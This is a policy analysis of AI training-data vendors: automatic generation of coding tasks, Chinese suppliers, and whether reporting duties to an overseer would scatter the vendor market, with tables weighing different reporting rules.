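Models have come closest to replacing vendors in coding. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which built coding tasks automatically from public code on GitHub. It began with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, and kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model then wrote instructions for installing each program. The pipeline accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the starting number.

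Another project, SWE-smith, has a model install a working program and plant bugs in it. The program's existing tests then check that each bug breaks something. Kourabi and Patel suspect that frontier labs combine the two methods.

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At the usual vendor prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, buying that many would have cost between $4.9 million and $49 million. Vendors' tasks may be better, but a lab with a good pipeline can make many useful coding tasks on its own.

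Automatic tests also have flaws. 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark also drawn from GitHub, after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rest probably had fewer faults. Still, these faults remained even though people had checked the benchmark by hand before its release.

Outside coding, the difficulty is grading. A test can show whether a program runs, but grading a legal memo takes judgment. 虎嗅 reports that some office tasks have rubrics with 40 or 50 conditions, and a few have more than 100. Models can write rubrics, and Kourabi and Patel expect them to get better at it, but in January 2026 labs still preferred rubrics written by people. Labs can also reword and rearrange the data they buy. According to 虎嗅, model makers turn 100,000 purchased items into as many as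 300,000 this way, so a vendor's sales understate how much training its data supports.

Wing argued that if models could already automate the whole process, labs would have built it themselves and the market wouldn't exist. That inference was fair early in 2026 but is weaker now. By November ChinaTalk had suggested that once a vendor's product has aged, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra make the environment as buy it. ChinaTalk was making an argument about vendors' incentives, and it cited no lab that had done this.

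Vendors use models heavily as well. Mercor told PYMNTS that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Those salaries exclude contractors, so the ratio does not show that models do most of the work. Mercor pays contractors $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If its 400 employees earned an average of $300,000, it would spend $360 million a year on models, about a quarter of what it pays contractors.

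### Suppliers in other countries

China has the clearest alternative to American vendors. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and writers 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $14 to $70) per task to show a model how they would draft legal advice, assess a company's profitability or assign work to a software agent. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for experts to take a larger part in this kind of work.

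Independent suppliers are growing too. 虎嗅 reported that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. UniPat has published a benchmark of 106 tasks in 23 business programs, so it can build the sort of product that American environment startups sell.

Dagher gives reasons to doubt them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" there comparable to the American one, and a co-founder of Z.ai described China's good data as scattered. These remarks may be out of date, since 虎嗅 (Huxiu) puts China only six to twelve months behind Silicon Valley. A better reason for doubt is that the large Chinese labs still paid American vendors a great deal in 2026, even though Chinese suppliers are cheaper.

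For now, Chinese suppliers can replace American ones for work in Chinese and for much ordinary office work. They have less to offer on American law or banking practice. Their ownership may also put buyers off. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly invested in UniPat, so ByteDance would have the same reason to avoid it that Google had to avoid Scale. OpenAI would have even more reason not to show its models' weaknesses to a platform owned by Alibaba.

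### Would monitoring scatter the market?

Clients left Scale because a rival might see their work. If a vendor sent reports to an overseer, its clients might leave for the same reason, and they have at least four alternatives. Orders would move to firms that don't report, or the labs would do the work in-house. Either shift would reduce the market concentration that the monitoring relied on.

Voluntary reporting by vendors looks especially fragile. Rivals courted Scale's clients within days of its deal with Meta. The first vendor to cooperate with an overseer could expect rivals to court its clients too, so no vendor has a commercial reason to go first.

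The breach at Mercor is a useful test of buyers' dependence because it exposed clients to outsiders without giving a rival any stake in the vendor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its contracts, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations but stayed. Mercor said the effect on customers' data was very limited, which may have reassured the two labs, but they still put up with a serious security failure to keep a supplier they valued.

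Labs seem to fear most that a competitor will own a supplier they share. AI Central describes another case, in which Anthropic bought Stainless, whose software OpenAI and Google also relied on, and announced that it would shut down the hosted service. An overseer that sells no models doesn't pose these dangers, so most labs might complain about the reports but stay with their vendors.

A lab running a banned project would worry mainly about the overseer seeing its orders, so it could stop buying from vendors that report them even if every other buyer stayed. Market shares would barely change, and an overseer looking at them would conclude that monitoring had not driven buyers away.

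### Three replies

Governments could remove the reason to switch vendors by imposing the same duty on all of them. All American banks have to report suspicious transactions, for example, so a customer who dislikes the rule gains little by moving to another bank. The comparison is imperfect because a lab can make its own tasks more easily than a customer can set up a bank.

The invented lab from the coverage calculation would have to replace 37.5 of every 100 tasks to do without the four largest vendors. It makes 50 of the rest itself and buys the other 12.5 from smaller vendors.

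| Who has to report | How the lab responds | Tasks that show up in reports |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest vendors | Changes nothing | 37.5 |
| Four largest vendors | Moves a third of its orders with them to smaller vendors | 25 |
| All vendors | Changes nothing | 50 |
| All vendors | Makes a quarter of what it used to buy | 37.5 |
| All vendors and the lab | Changes nothing | 100, half of them on the lab's word alone |

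Even if a lab responded by moving up to a quarter of its purchases in-house, a duty on every vendor would cover at least as much as a duty on the four largest would if the lab changed nothing. The wider rule is therefore safer, though it would add paperwork for startups with fewer than 20 people. Exempting them would bring back the original problem by giving labs a reason to prefer exempt firms, so lighter requirements for small vendors would be better.

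The second reply is to promise strict confidentiality, but Scale's clients left despite such promises. An overseer's promise should be easier to believe because an overseer has no competing product. But people still remember what they learned when they change jobs, which was the problem with Alexandr Wang's move to Meta, and any lab would want to hire an inspector who had spent three years reading other labs' orders. Confidentiality rules would need to cover where inspectors can work afterwards, as well as where the files are kept.

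The third reply, and the only one that covers tasks labs build in-house, is to put duties on labs as well as vendors. Labs already hold much of the necessary information. Anthropic's platform for dealing with vendors, for instance, presumably lists them. But outsiders cannot confirm what a lab reports about its own tasks without inspectors who have access or employees willing to talk.

Together, the three replies answer most of the argument when labs obey the law. A lab that makes its banned tasks itself and leaves them out of its reports would still get past all three. A duty on only the largest vendors is best avoided, because it gives labs a reason to leave the firms an overseer can see.

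### Signs of concentration or dispersal

The next few years should show whether Dagher's view of the market or Anthropic's purchasing strategy wins out.

| What to watch | Sign of concentration | Sign of dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Environment firms supplying Anthropic | A handful, down from more than a dozen in early 2026 | More than a dozen, with new names every year |
| Large vendors' gross margins | They hold or rise, as Mercor's did between 2025 and mid-2026 | They fall as labs play sellers off against each other |
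| New entrants | No newcomer passes $100 million a year | More firms grow as micro1 and AfterQuery did |
| Office tasks written by models | Labs keep paying experts for them | Published tests show that they train a model as well as expert-written ones |
| Chinese labs' spending with American vendors | It grows with their training budgets | It shrinks as UniPat and its rivals grow |

Rising margins could also mean that demand is temporarily outpacing supply. Mercor estimates that labs have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, according to 虎嗅, though as a seller it has an incentive to give a low figure.

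An overseer should watch in-house building more closely than vendors' market shares, because the largest vendors' share can rise while they see fewer of a lab's tasks. This could happen if labs made all their routine tasks themselves and bought only the hardest ones, from three or four firms. Suppose the lab in the last example cut its purchases from 50 tasks in every 100 to 20, while the four largest vendors' share of those purchases rose from 75% to 90%. The vendor market would look more like a chokepoint, but those four vendors would see 18 tasks in every 100, down from 37.5.
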